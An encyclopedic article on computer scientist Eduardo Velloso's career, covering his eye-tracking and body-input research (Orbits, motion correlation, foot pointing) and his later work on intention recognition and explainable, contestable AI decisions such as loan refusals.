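# Eduardo Velloso: Career and Research from Gaze Interaction to Contestable AI

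## Education, appointments and fields of work

Eduardo Velloso is a professor of computer science at the University of Sydney who works on human-computer interaction (HCI), the study and design of how people use computers. Velloso studied computer engineering in Rio de Janeiro, earned a doctorate at Lancaster University in England and then worked for years at the University of Melbourne. Much of Velloso's early work was on eye tracking, in which a sensor measures where a person is looking so that software can respond. Later papers are about artificial intelligence, particularly how people understand and challenge the decisions software makes about them.

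Gaze interaction and contestable AI are related subjects. In the doctoral thesis *From Head to Toe*, Velloso (2015) distinguished between explicit and implicit input from a person's movements. Explicit input is a deliberate command, such as a wave of the hand that turns a page. Implicit input is information that a system infers from what a person does anyway, such as walking, sitting or lifting a weight. The eyes supply both. A person can look at a button to press it, but an eye tracker can also use ordinary eye movements as evidence of attention and sometimes of what the person means to do next. Software that draws such conclusions judges people from data they did not set out to give, so an interface designer can fairly ask whether those people can learn what it concluded and object.

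In research on that question, an algorithmic decision is a decision about a person made by a computer system, or by a human relying on its output. A bank makes one when it turns down a loan because its software gave the applicant a low score. Explainability is the degree to which the applicant can get understandable reasons for the score. Contestability is the applicant's ability to challenge the refusal and have it reviewed. An applicant may well get a clear explanation but have nowhere to take a complaint.

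The order of his publications fits this account. *Eduardo Velloso* on CSAuthors, an index of computer-science papers, lists at least 135 items from 2011 to 2025. The titles up to 2017 are mainly about weight lifting, feet, gaze and games. A 2018 paper combines gaze with AI planning to recognise what people intend to do, a 2019 paper deals with ethical opinions about facial analysis and automated decisions, and the first paper on contestability dates from 2021. Velloso has also continued to work on gaze. The University of Melbourne's *Prof Eduardo Velloso* page lists a 2026 review of research on gaze and speech as joint forms of input.

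### Rio de Janeiro and Lancaster

Velloso's first degree was a bachelor's in computer engineering from the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro. In the thesis acknowledgements, Velloso credits Hugo Fuks with inspiring a career in research, and Alessandro Garcia with the introductions that led to Lancaster.

Velloso kept publishing with his Brazilian collaborators after the move. He co-wrote a 2011 paper on using networked everyday objects to improve people's health, given at a Brazilian symposium, with Fuks, Wallace Ugulino, and two of his Lancaster supervisors, Hans Gellersen and Andreas Bulling. The same five people published a study of weight lifting in 2013. This early research used data from the body, before Velloso began working with data from the eyes. Other early titles in the CSAuthors entry, from 2011 and 2012, concern wearable computing for beginners, monitoring elderly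 people, and classifying body postures using accelerometers, sensors that measure acceleration.

Gellersen and Bulling supervised the whole thesis at Lancaster's School of Computing and Communications, and Jason Alexander joined them for the later chapters. Velloso signed the thesis declaration on 28 April 2015. The thesis covers feedback for weight lifters, controlling a computer with the feet, and combining eye, hand and foot input in three-dimensional interfaces. Velloso lists ten related papers from 2011 to 2015, all co-written. He credits Adalberto Simeone with running one of the studies, and Carl Oechsner, Katharina Sachmann and Markus Wirth with helping to design and build an arcade machine that sensed the player's whole body.

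The method Velloso describes there is to design a system or technique, build it, and evaluate it with users. When little was known about a topic, Velloso ran experiments first. For instance, no one had brought together the scattered literature on foot-operated computers, so Velloso and colleagues surveyed it, built a tracker from a Kinect (Microsoft's depth-sensing camera) mounted under a desk, and measured how well people could point with their feet.

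Velloso kept publishing from Lancaster after submitting the thesis. *Orbits*, a paper by Esteves, Velloso and colleagues published later in 2015, introduced a way of controlling a smartwatch with the eyes. Velloso's listed affiliation was still Lancaster, while Bulling had moved to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken. In a news item about the technique, Lancaster University (2016) also described Velloso as one of its researchers.

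### Melbourne

Velloso next held a research fellowship at the Microsoft Research Centre for Social Natural User Interfaces at the University of Melbourne. The fellowship fell somewhere between 2015, when the smartwatch paper still listed a Lancaster address, and 2018, when Velloso was already a lecturer.

The centre suited Velloso's background. A natural user interface is one that people control by voice, gesture, gaze, body movement or touch, with less need for a keyboard and mouse. According to CIO's *Microsoft Kinect research centre opens in Melbourne* (2013), the university launched the $8 million centre in December 2013 with Microsoft and the government of Victoria. Microsoft's *Getting social down under, NUI style* presented it as the world's first joint research centre for the use of such interfaces in social situations. Its director was Frank Vetere, a professor of HCI who, as Building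 4.0 CRC's *Prof. Frank Vetere* records, also co-founded and led Melbourne's HCI group. In 2015, Velloso and Vetere wrote a paper with Marcus Carter and Newn on tracking gaze and gestures with the Kinect.

Velloso moved from the centre to a lectureship in Melbourne's School of Computing and Information Systems. Conffab's speaker biography, *Eduardo Velloso*, listed this post in connection with the Design 2018 conference. In *Designing User Experiences with Eye Tracking*, a talk to designers, Velloso said the work on the eyes had begun about five years earlier at Lancaster and continued in Melbourne. Many people know eye tracking as a replacement for the hands, for users who cannot operate a mouse. Velloso called that research very important but focused the talk on using the eyes together with the hands. Velloso had already taken this position on the feet in the thesis, treating them as a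 supplement to manual control for anyone at a desk and not only as an assistive technology.

Velloso later became a senior lecturer. An undated feature from that period, the University of Melbourne's *Interactive technologies to help you focus*, describes research on attention among students and office workers. The researchers planned to find out which sensors and algorithms could reveal a person's cognitive state, then design interventions to support people whose concentration was failing. Like his thesis, this research involved implicit input, but it concerned the user's mind rather than the body. Mistakes also matter more here, because students would care about being wrongly classified as inattentive.

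In the same feature, Velloso compared the approach to the arts: "I like to think of technology as my main design material." Velloso holds that a designer must explore a sensor that nobody fully understands before deciding what to make with it, just as a sculptor has to learn what clay will do. With eye trackers, this meant learning the limits of eyes as well as those of the device. The feature's example is a simulator for physiotherapy students, who must learn to press on a patient's spine with the right force. Velloso's team watched physiotherapists teach, drew on psychology to understand how people learn movements, and used engineering to build and program the device.

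Velloso spent a good part of these years supervising students. Brandon Syiem wrote a master's thesis on gaze with Velloso and then, between 2019 and 2023, a doctorate on the limits of attention in augmented reality, which overlays digital content on a view of the real world. Jorge Goncalves and Tilman Dingler co-supervised the doctorate. Velloso and the AI researcher Tim Miller also supervised Henrietta Lyons, whose research on contestability is the main reason Velloso's name appears in debates about algorithmic decisions.

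*Orbits* won a best paper award in 2015 at UIST, a leading conference on interface technology. In 2019 the journal *ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction* named "Motion Correlation" its best paper of 2017. The article reviews the principle behind *Orbits*, in which a person selects a moving object by following its motion. Velloso wrote it with Carter, Newn, Esteves, Clarke and Gellersen, a group drawn from both the Lancaster and the Melbourne collaborations. CHI, the main conference in HCI, gave best paper awards to a study of fitness apps led by Aladwan in 2019 and to a study led by Syiem in 2021, on how digital content in augmented reality draws attention away from everything else. According to Syiem, the 2021 award went to the top one per cent of 2,844 submissions.

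The University of Sydney's *Professor Eduardo Velloso* page lists more honours, but none for a paper on algorithmic decisions or contestability. Velloso's research prizes are for work on interaction techniques, immersive systems and HCI methods. The contestability studies are fewer and more recent, so the absence of prizes is not a measure of their quality. It does mean that the reputation Velloso brought to the subject came from other work.

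### Sydney

Velloso now holds a chair at Sydney, though the date of the move is known only roughly. *Practice-informed Patterns for Organising Large Groups in Distributed Mixed Reality Collaboration* (Wong, Sánchez Esquivel et al., 2024), presented at CHI in May 2024, still gives a Melbourne address for Velloso, the last of its five authors. Yet Syiem gives May 2024 as the start of a postdoctoral post at Sydney under Velloso's supervision. Authors settle the details of a conference paper some months ahead, so the two records are compatible and suggest that Velloso moved in the first half of 2024 or shortly before. Velloso was certainly there by November 2024, when advertising a summer school "here in sunny Sydney", and remains an honorary professorial fellow at Melbourne.

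The University of Sydney lists Velloso's current research areas as immersive systems, human-AI interaction, and the theory and methodology of HCI. Immersive systems surround the user with digital content or mix it into the room, usually through a headset. Velloso is particularly interested in mixed reality for people who work together from different places. Wong and colleagues give the example of a lecture, where anyone who walks into the hall can tell the professor from the students by where they stand and sit, but a student who joins by video call sees only a grid of identical rectangles. Headsets can restore some of these cues by aligning a whiteboard or desk in one room with its counterpart in another, so that when people turn or point, others can understand them.

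Researchers had tested such systems mostly on pairs. To learn what happens with large groups, Wong and colleagues worked with ten professionals who design collaborative events. The designers tried the technology, explained in interviews how they arrange physical and digital spaces, and made rough prototypes. From this work, the researchers derived eight patterns for arranging large groups across several rooms. The patterns are proposals based on the designers' experience, and nobody had yet shown that they work with a large group wearing headsets. The researchers offer them as a starting point for such tests.

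Sydney's second area, human-AI interaction, includes the work on decisions and explanations, but has widened as chatbots have spread. Papers from 2026 listed on the University of Melbourne page examine how AI summaries influence people's opinions on social media, and how users judge whether to trust an interface in which several language models work together. Another is about young people on Character.AI, a service where users talk to chatbots that play characters. Velloso had already worked with Annabel Blake and Marcus Carter, the co-author from his Melbourne years, on an analysis of children's use of the service.

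Velloso is also interested in methodology, which affects how far the field's results can be trusted. HCI researchers commonly use a questionnaire called the NASA-TLX to ask people how demanding a task was. In a Bluesky post announcing a new review, Velloso (2025) asked whether the questionnaire deserves its popularity. An earlier paper, a critique of how HCI researchers use measurements of electrical activity in the skin, received an honourable mention at CHI in 2021. Velloso has also written on using causal models to build theory, and in January 2025 taught at a free five-day school at Sydney on research methods for virtual and mixed reality. According to the XR Research Methods Summer School's *Call for Participation*, the programme began on Monday morning with philosophy and went on to statistics, qualitative data analysis and theory building. The other instructors were Kasper Hornbæk,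 Joanna Bergström and Jarrod Knibbe.

Velloso teaches two units in Sydney's regular curriculum, Pervasive Computing, which covers computers built into everyday objects and surroundings, and Computing Professionalism. In 2022, Melbourne's engineering faculty gave Velloso an award for innovative teaching. The University of Sydney lists three research students' projects under Velloso's name, all on immersive systems. Two are about collaboration in mixed reality, and the third is about how a person's circumstances, such as walking or having their hands full, make it harder to use a headset.

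## Using the body and the eyes to control computers

Velloso's doctoral thesis presents three propositions and supports each with several studies, nearly all of them joint work. The first is that people's natural movements reveal what they are doing, how well they are doing it, and what state they are in. The second is that the feet are a useful way to control a computer, even for people who have full use of their hands. The third is that designers can create new kinds of interaction if they treat parts of the body as separate inputs and combine them.

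### Weights, feet and pinches

Researchers had already built systems that could tell one weight-lifting exercise from another. Velloso wanted software to recognise whether someone was doing an exercise properly. This requires a standard, so Velloso defined the quality of a movement as how closely it follows its specification. In a study with Bulling, Gellersen, Ugulino and Fuks, six men aged 20 to 28 did ten biceps curls correctly and ten with each of four common mistakes, such as throwing the hips forward or lifting the dumbbell only halfway. Motion sensors on a glove, an armband, a belt and the dumbbell recorded the movements. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones.

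The classifier was right 98% of the time when its training data included other recordings of the same men. When the researchers trained it on five men and tested it on the sixth, accuracy fell to 78%. Accuracy in a gym would likely be closer to the lower figure, since a new member arrives with no recordings. That is still far better than guessing, which would be right about 20% of the time, but six young men are a small sample. The classifier can also recognize only the mistakes in its training data, and nobody can record every possible mistake for every exercise, however many volunteers take part.

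Velloso's next system therefore compared the user's movement with a description of the correct one. With live feedback, eight men with little or no experience made 79% fewer mistakes in the biceps curl. They also made 23% fewer in a harder exercise, the lateral raise, but that difference was not statistically significant. The system's weakness was its reliance on the description. Ten experienced lifters gave the joint angles they considered right, but their own movements differed from those angles by about 11 degrees on average. The last system in the series, MotionMA, instead learned the movement from an expert's demonstration.

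For the feet, Velloso worked with Alexander, Bulling and Gellersen. Sixteen people sat at a desk in their socks and steered a cursor with one foot while the Kinect under the desk tracked it. They clicked with a hand-held mouse, because the researchers wanted to time the foot's movement and a foot tap might have added a delay. The targets were either two vertical bars, which needed only side-to-side movement, or a ring of circles. The researchers fitted the results to Fitts's law, the standard model of pointing:

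$$T = a + b\,\log_2\left(\frac{A}{W} + 1\right)$$

Here *T* is the time to reach a target, *A* its distance and *W* its width, while *a* and *b* are constants estimated from the data. For the right foot moving sideways, *a* was 99 milliseconds and *b* was 561. A target about 17 times as far away as it is wide would therefore take about 2.4 seconds to reach. With the ring of circles, the same distance and width give about 3.5 seconds.

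Throughput, a measure that combines speed and accuracy, averaged 1.75 bits per second for the bars and 1.15 for the ring. Earlier studies had found 3.7 to 4.9 for the mouse, so a foot is a poor substitute for a mouse, though its throughput falls within the range for touchpads. Which foot people used made no significant difference. They found pivoting on the heel easiest, and tired quickly when they dragged or lifted the foot. Velloso proposed only that feet can help the hands, and a later experiment in the thesis supports this more directly. When people moved a rectangle with the mouse and resized it at the same time, they resized it about as well with their feet as with the mouse's scroll wheel.

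Velloso's study of combined inputs, with Turner, Alexander, Bulling and Gellersen, paired gaze with hand gestures. Twelve people moved objects around a 3D scene on a laptop. In the gaze version, they looked at an object, pinched finger and thumb together to grab it, and moved the hand to carry it. They also tried two techniques that used only the hand, which steered either a flat cursor across the screen or a small sphere through the depth of the scene.

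Moving one cube onto another took 3.8 seconds with gaze, 4.8 with the flat cursor and 6.0 with the sphere. Nearly all of the time saved was in reaching the object, which took 0.16 seconds with the eyes and more than a second with the hand. Pinching and carrying took about the same time with every technique. Eleven of the twelve participants liked gaze best.

When participants sorted twelve chess pieces by colour in a crowded scene, gaze was again fastest, at 2.3 seconds a piece against 3.7 and 4.5 for the other two techniques. But they put 11% of the pieces in the wrong place with gaze, compared with 7% using the flat cursor and 2% using the sphere, though only the difference between gaze and the sphere was statistically significant. Whether the speed is worth the errors depends on how serious a mistake would be. In a task like arranging virtual furniture, mistakes are easy to undo.

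### What eyes are good for

In the talk to designers, Velloso attributed this kind of inaccuracy partly to the equipment and partly to human vision. People see in fine detail only in a small central region, roughly the size of a thumb at arm's length, so even a perfect eye tracker would identify only an area of interest rather than an exact point. Velloso advised using gaze to select the area and the hands for precise input. One example was Gaze-touch, a system by Ken Pfeuffer that applies a touch gesture wherever the user is looking, so a person can draw with a pen in one place and select something elsewhere without moving the hand there.

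Most eye trackers also have to be calibrated before they can tell where on a screen someone is looking. The person looks at a series of dots while the software learns to convert eye positions into screen positions. Passers-by will not do this for a display in a shopping street. Velloso avoided calibration by using movement. Eyes normally rest on one spot and then jump to another, and they cannot trace a smooth circle unless they are following something that moves, such as a circling dot. Following a target this way is called smooth pursuit, and software can detect it from relative movement alone, without knowing exactly where the person is looking.

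Gaze control still has a problem that researchers call the Midas touch. People use their eyes to look at things, so an interface that responds to every glance will do things they didn't intend. Designers usually add a delay or require a hand action to confirm. Velloso suggested that they could also make use of the conflict between looking at things and controlling them, as in a game by Mélodie Vidal in which players drag small creatures to safety and glare at dinosaurs to frighten them off. This is a good idea for a game, but it is harder to see how it would help with a phone menu, where an accidental selection is just an error. Smooth pursuit looks more promising for ordinary controls.

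### How Orbits works

Esteves and colleagues applied smooth pursuit to smartwatches, which have tiny screens and normally require the wearer's free hand. They adopted a matching method that Vidal and colleagues had proposed for moving objects on other displays. A selection in Orbits goes as follows:

1. The watch shows several controls, each with a dot circling it. The dots differ in starting position, direction or speed. In a music player, one dot might go clockwise to raise the volume and another anticlockwise to lower it.
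2. The wearer follows the dot for the function they want. The eyes settle into its movement in less than 0.3 seconds.
3. The tracker records the gaze position 30 times a second, and the software keeps the most recent second of readings.
4. For each dot, the software computes how well the gaze readings match the dot's path over that second, horizontally and vertically, and keeps the lower of the two scores.
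5. If that score is above 0.8, the software activates the control.

The score is Pearson's correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1. For gaze positions *g* and target positions *t* along one axis, it is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (g_i - \bar{g})(t_i - \bar{t})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (g_i - \bar{g})^2 \, \sum_i (t_i - \bar{t})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages over the window. Here is an illustrative example with four readings on the horizontal axis. Target A moves through positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and target B through 4, 3, 2, 1. The tracker reports the gaze at 11, 12, 12, 15.

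The gaze readings average 12.5 and differ from that average by −1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and 2.5. Target A's positions average 2.5 and differ from that average by −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. Multiplying the paired differences and adding the products gives 2.25 + 0.25 − 0.25 + 3.75 = 6. The squared differences add up to 9 for the gaze and 5 for the target, so the correlation is 6/√(9 × 5), or about 0.89. Target B has the same differences as A with the signs reversed, so its correlation is about −0.89. On this axis, A passes the threshold and B is far below it.

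The gaze readings stay about ten units away from target A, but this doesn't affect the score because subtracting the averages removes any constant offset. The division removes differences of scale. A tracker that always places the gaze too far to the right, or uses different units from the watch, therefore produces the same score as an accurate one, so the method can work without calibrating the tracker to each user.

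Keeping the lower score matters because two circling dots can move identically along one axis. If they start at the top of a circle and move in opposite directions, their vertical movements are the same and only their horizontal movements differ.

### Accuracy and false activations

Esteves and colleagues chose the one-second window and the 0.8 threshold after a first study, in which twelve people followed dots on a laptop screen. When the dots moved around the largest circles at 120 degrees a second, the software recognised 96% of attempts. The researchers also recorded people's eye movements as they read an article, watched a talk and played a video game, and checked how often these would have triggered an imaginary dot moving at the same speed. This would have happened in about one window in 140. That would add up to many accidental selections over a day, so it would be better for a watch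 to show its dots only when there is something to select.

The second study used a real smartwatch and a head-mounted eye tracker that was not calibrated to the watch's display. Twelve people each followed one dot among 2, 4, 8 or 16 with their eyes. When the dots moved at 120 degrees a second, the software picked the right one from up to eight with an average accuracy of 83% and no false selections. Across all speeds, with up to eight dots, it made a false selection in 2.1% of the trials in which people were only reading the time. With sixteen dots, false selections rose to 10% and the rate of correct selections fell to 39%.

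These results come from people sitting at a desk with the arm on a stand. When participants later tried three sample applications while standing, walking or riding a stationary bike, the researchers asked for their opinions but did not measure error rates. First reactions were confused ("it looks a bit chaotic"), and ease of use scored between 4.1 and 5.3 out of 7. The study did not compare the technique with other ways of operating a watch.

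### From one technique to a principle

Orbits is one case of a more general principle, which Velloso, Carter and colleagues (2017) defined in *Motion Correlation* by three properties: each available object shows a motion, the user chooses an object by making a corresponding movement, and the match between the two determines the selection. The user can move their eyes, a hand or another part of the body. They compared this with clicking a mouse, which depends on the pointer being over the button, and typing a command, which depends on the command's meaning. Motion correlation needs neither a shared set of coordinates nor a vocabulary of gestures, because the display shows people the movement to make.

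"Motion Correlation: Selecting Objects by Matching Their Movement" credits John Williamson and Roderick Murray-Smith with the first description of the technique, an interface in which objects drift at random and the user selects one by holding it steady. The paper reviews the idea and draws guidelines from five systems that Velloso or his co-authors had helped build, including Orbits and PathSync, which uses hand gestures.

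The review also helps to explain the results on the watch. It reports that when the eyes follow a repeating movement, they move almost entirely smoothly below about 0.4 cycles a second and jump more often above that. In the second Orbits study, correct selections fell from 84% when the dots moved at 120 degrees a second (0.33 cycles) to 71% at 180 degrees (0.5 cycles) and 57% at 240 degrees (0.67 cycles), as one would expect if the eyes were having more trouble following the dots.

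Slower dots cover less of the circle in a second, which gives the software less movement to compare. Designers could use a longer time window, but then every selection would take longer. Orbits already needs a second of matching movement, and Esteves and colleagues accepted that touch can be quicker when there are only a few options. People also can't keep matching a dot's movement indefinitely, at least by hand. Velloso and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Jean-Daniel Fekete and others in which people copied moving dots with a mouse. Participants needed 1 to 1.5 seconds to get in step, stayed in step for another second or two, and then began to drift.

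Raising the threshold involves a similar compromise, because it prevents some accidental selections but also rejects some deliberate ones. No single threshold can separate targets whose paths are alike. If several dots travel up the same side of a square, one behind another, their relative movements are identical until the first one turns the corner.

### Replacing a threshold with probabilities

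Velloso and Morimoto (2021), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Motion Correlation Selection Techniques*, showed that circles have a milder version of this problem. They simulated ten dots on a circle and compared the dots' movements over a short window. One dot had a correlation of 0.96 with its neighbour and 0.85 with the next one along, so if a person followed it perfectly, three dots would exceed the 0.8 threshold.

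The usual fix is to take whichever dot scores highest. Velloso and Morimoto objected that this ignores the other plausible answers, which are useful information. Using a fixed threshold means treating a score of 0.81 as certain and a score of 0.79 as impossible. In the recordings from the first Orbits study, they found that scores for people following a dot overlapped with scores for people doing something else.

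They proposed treating selection as a problem of inference. The unknown is the user's intention, which may be any of the targets or none of them. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an intention depends on how likely the observed scores would be if the person had it, and on how common that intention is to begin with:

$$P(\text{intention} \mid \text{scores}) \propto P(\text{scores} \mid \text{intention}) \times P(\text{intention})$$

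Designers can estimate the middle term from recordings of people following targets and of people doing other tasks. The last term lets them include what they already know, such as that a person wearing an eye tracker is usually not trying to select anything, or that some menu items are more popular than others.

The software then looks at all the probabilities together and computes their entropy, a measure of how undecided it still is:

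$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Suppose three possibilities have probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10. The entropy is about 1.37 bits, and the software should wait. When one dot turns a corner, the probabilities become 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05, and the entropy drops to about 0.57 bits, so the software can select. This lets it select quickly in clear cases and take longer in ambiguous ones, which a fixed rule for each target does not allow.

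Designers still have to set a threshold for how low the entropy must fall, and Velloso and Morimoto recommend finding it by experiment. But the new threshold applies to the system's overall uncertainty, which is closer to what a designer cares about than the score of one dot. Their evidence came from simulations and existing recordings, so it does not show how much better real users would do with the new rule.

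The same analysis showed that the scoring was faulty because it depended on where the dot was on the circle. With identical noise, a simulated gaze scored 0.98 on one part of the circle and 0.85 on another, where the dot moved almost horizontally and the noise hid its small vertical movement. Someone following the dot equally well throughout could therefore pass on one part and fail on another. Rotating the data before computing the correlation, as Carter, Velloso and others had done for PathSync, removes this effect.

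Orbits tolerates errors in the position of a gaze reading much better than errors in its angle. If the wearer tilts the watch relative to their head, the circle in the tracker's view turns too, and one dot's movement can look like another's. Velloso and Morimoto suggested correcting for this with a camera on the tracker or a motion sensor in the watch.

Simulation can also narrow down designs before researchers recruit volunteers. For Orbits, the simulated maximum was 14 to 22 dots, depending on speed. In the earlier experiment, eight dots had worked and sixteen had been too many. The simulated eye follows its target perfectly, so the simulated figures are upper limits. Velloso and Morimoto warned against using such results as an excuse to skip user tests.

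### Gaze with speech and touch

Velloso's 2026 review covers gaze and speech, which complement each other. Someone who says "put that over there" specifies the action but not the object or the place, and their gaze may indicate both. *Augmenting speech transcripts of VR recordings with gaze, pointing, and visual context* (2025) describes an early system, "Put-That-There", that solved this problem with hand gestures. A more recent system, GazePointAR, uses gaze, pointing and the conversation so far to interpret vague questions spoken to a headset.

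Velloso had worked on this pairing before the review with Anam Ahmad Khan, Newn, James Bailey and others. In 2021 they published GAVIN, a system for taking spoken notes with the help of gaze, and in 2022 they published a paper on gaze and speech as implicit input. Newer research cites both. *Eyes on Many* (2026) compares gaze, hand and voice as ways to select several objects at once in extended reality, which includes virtual and augmented reality. *IntenBot* (2026) uses large language models to work out what people want from a robot when their input is imprecise. A rough glance may be enough when the user also speaks, whereas Orbits had to get a complete command from gaze alone.

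Touch is still used to make gaze more exact. In *GazeTune* (2026), the eyes drive the interaction and touch input then refines it, much as Velloso had recommended to designers.

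## From reading people's gaze to explaining AI decisions

In Melbourne, Velloso began to combine gaze with AI planning, the branch of AI that finds sequences of actions leading to a goal. He did this in a joint project between the Microsoft-backed research centre and the university's AI and Autonomy Lab. The project's members were Velloso, Tim Miller, Ronal Singh, Joshua Newn, Liz Sonenberg and Frank Vetere. According to the University of Melbourne's *Multimodal human-agent collaboration*, AI systems rely on models that are never complete, so they often fail in unforeseen situations that people handle far better. The researchers wanted ordinary users to be able to share their knowledge with a running system through gaze, touch or other natural input.

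### Guessing a plan from a glance

Their first joint results were in intention recognition, which means inferring a person's goal or plan from observed behaviour. *Combining Planning with Gaze for Online Human Intention Recognition* (Singh, Miller and colleagues, 2018) used the board game Ticket to Ride, in which players claim train routes between neighbouring cities in North America. Each player holds secret tickets for pairs of cities and earns points for connecting them. Only one player can claim each route, so a player who guesses an opponent's destination can block the way.

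A player's moves give away part of the plan. If someone starting in Santa Fe claims the route to Denver, they are probably not heading for Oklahoma, because they could have gone there directly. Seattle, Calgary and Winnipeg all remain possible. If the player then keeps looking at the route between Helena and Seattle, Seattle becomes the best guess. The software follows the same reasoning:

1. It starts with a list of candidate goals, the pairs of cities the player may be trying to connect.
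2. For each goal, a planner finds an ideal plan from scratch and another that includes the routes the player has already claimed. The more routes the two plans share, the better the player's moves fit that goal.
3. An eye tracker records how long and how often the player looks at each route. These figures produce a score that rises quickly at first and then levels off, so that a route the player studied earlier does not drown out a new interest.
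4. The software turns the gaze scores into starting probabilities and adjusts them according to how well the moves fit.

For an intention *i*, the last step is

$$P(i \mid \text{moves}, \text{gaze}) \propto P(\text{moves} \mid i) \times P(i \mid \text{gaze})$$

Suppose the moves alone cannot separate Seattle from Calgary, fitting each at 0.45 and Oklahoma at 0.10. Gaze gives Seattle a probability of 0.50 and the other two 0.25 each. Multiplying the two sets of values gives 0.225, 0.1125 and 0.025, and dividing each product by their total gives about 0.62 for Seattle, 0.31 for Calgary and 0.07 for Oklahoma.

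Velloso and Morimoto later applied Bayes' rule to motion correlation in much the same way, but with gaze as explicit input rather than implicit input like that of the board-game players.

To test the method, the researchers recruited twenty pairs of players and put the players in each pair in separate rooms. Each pair played an ordinary game, then another in which one player could see a live heatmap of where the other was looking. The observed players knew that the researchers were tracking their eyes, but not that their opponents could see where they looked. The researchers then ran the software on the records of the twenty observed players, with and without the gaze data.

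They counted a prediction as correct if the route was among the ten that the software rated most likely, out of 79. The software was right 71% of the time with gaze and 47% without it. Gaze helped even more on the stricter test of counting only the top guess, raising accuracy from 23% to 55%. With gaze, the software predicted a move an average of 327 seconds before the player made it, compared with 233 seconds without gaze, in games that lasted about 21 minutes. The extra data did not noticeably slow the calculation.

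Gaze improved prediction accuracy in sixteen of the twenty games, made no difference in three, and reduced it in one. In that game, the players were trying to block each other and kept having to change their plans, so where they had looked was a poor guide to what they would do next. The planner's list of possible goals also did not include blocking. An assistant for surgeons or drivers would have the same problem whenever its users had aims that its designers had not thought of.

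The observed players had no reason to hide their intentions, either. A player who knows an opponent is watching can stare at a city they don't care about, and Newn, Velloso and others published a separate paper in 2018 on using gaze to mislead opponents. Singh and colleagues returned to their method in *Combining gaze and AI planning for online human intention recognition* (2020), with experiments involving 40 people and a multi-player board game.

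Newn, Singh and colleagues (2019) then put the predictions to use in *Designing Interactions with Intention-Aware Gaze-Enabled Artificial Agents*. They built an agent that watches a player's gaze during an online strategy game and offers help without being asked, and compared this with how people use each other's glances when they work together. They acknowledge Velloso's Discovery Early Career award from the Australian Research Council (project DE180100315).

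Velloso was also researching attention during this time. Of the 2019 and 2020 papers listed in *Eduardo Velloso*, one used thermal cameras and eye tracking to tell types of attention apart, and another studied what people's faces reveal about whether they are focused. Predictions about attention are harder to check than predictions about a game, because a player eventually claims a route or doesn't, while no such event shows whether someone was concentrating.

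### What people can learn from the machine

While this work continued, most of the same researchers were also studying how AI systems could explain themselves to people. The University of Melbourne's *Explainable artificial intelligence* lists Miller as the project's leader and Velloso, Singh, Sonenberg and Vetere among its staff. Newn is the only one of the six people on the gaze project who is not listed. The new group also included Henrietta Lyons, Mor Vered, the psychologist Piers Howe and Paul Dourish, a professor of informatics at the University of California, Irvine.

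Australian Research Council grant DP190103414 helped fund the project. The council's *Explanation in artificial intelligence* (2018) gives the full title as "Explanation in artificial intelligence: a human-centred approach" and lists the University of Melbourne as the recipient of A$380,000. The grant was originally due to run from 2019 to 2021 and was later extended to the end of 2022. The researchers promised tested methods for explaining AI decisions, drawing on computer science, cognitive psychology and HCI. These shared projects and co-authors are good evidence of how Velloso came to work on explanations, but not of why.

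Velloso's work on gaze and AI also overlapped in time. His 2019 publications include both the gaze-aware game agent and *Biometric Mirror*, a paper on people's opinions about facial analysis. The University of Sydney lists eight authors for *Biometric Mirror*, with N. Wouters first and Velloso, Newn and Vetere among the others. Velloso, Newn and Vetere had all previously worked on software that interprets people's gaze.

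In 2020 Velloso wrote a paper with Vered, Howe, Miller and Sonenberg on "demand-driven transparency" for people who monitor intelligent agents. The University of Queensland, where Miller later moved from Melbourne, lists it on its page *Professor Tim Miller*. Someone supervising an automated system needs to know whether to step in, while someone whose loan it has refused needs to know what to do next. The group's following studies were about the applicant.

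### Recourse and directive explanations

Recourse is a person's ability to obtain a different output by changing something the system takes into account. Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to someone who earns $48,000 but would have approved it at $51,000. The applicant has recourse if they can earn another $3,000. An applicant refused for defaulting on a loan in the past five years can do little except wait.

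"If your income had been $51,000, your loan would have been approved" is a counterfactual explanation. It describes how the facts would have to differ for the decision to change. Software usually looks for the smallest change that would be enough:

$$c^{*} = \arg\min_{c}\,\bigl[\,\text{loss}(f(c),\, y') + d(x, c)\,\bigr]$$

Here *x* is the applicant's data, *c* is an altered version of it, *f* is the model that makes the decision, and *y′* is the decision the applicant wants. The first term penalises versions that the model would still reject, and the second penalises versions that are far from the applicant's actual data.

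In *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021), Singh, Dourish, Miller, Velloso and colleagues pointed out that a counterfactual gives the applicant a target but no way of reaching it. A directive explanation adds the actions needed to get there. They treated finding those actions as a planning problem. The applicant's present data is the starting point, the counterfactual is the goal, and the planner looks for steps from one to the other, taking into account each step's cost and likelihood of working. In the board game, the researchers had used planning to infer a person's goal from their actions, whereas here the goal is already clear and the planner finds the actions.

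To find out whether people want such advice, the researchers wrote fifteen scenarios about loans, nine refused and six approved. In one, a customer called Evan earns $30,000 and asks to borrow $12,500. The model rejects the application, but would have approved it if Evan earned more than $42,000. Participants played the loan officer and ranked three explanations for the customer. The first gave only the counterfactual, the second added a general direction, such as reducing total debt, and the third added a specific action, such as paying off a car loan. The researchers padded the first explanation so that all three were about the same length.

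Seventy people took part online, and the researchers kept the answers of the 54 who seemed to be paying attention. Specific advice was the first choice in 49% of the 810 rankings, general advice in 26% and the plain counterfactual in 25%. The combined 75% for advice is weak evidence that people want it, because two of the three options contained advice and random choices would have produced 67%. The lead of specific advice over the plain counterfactual is more convincing. When the researchers removed general advice and gave its votes to each participant's next choice, specific advice won by 69% to 31%. They cautioned that people might have answered differently if they had been offered only two options.

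Advice about income was least welcome. In Evan's case, the directive explanations suggested a promotion, a new job or a second job, and many participants found this condescending or impolite. "Telling someone to get a better job is easier said than done," one wrote. The suggestions were much like those on financial advice websites, and Singh and colleagues thought that people might be comfortable reading such advice on their own but not receiving it in an explanation. Approved loans were another exception. Some participants preferred the plain counterfactual for these because it showed customers how close they were to the limit and so how to stay eligible.

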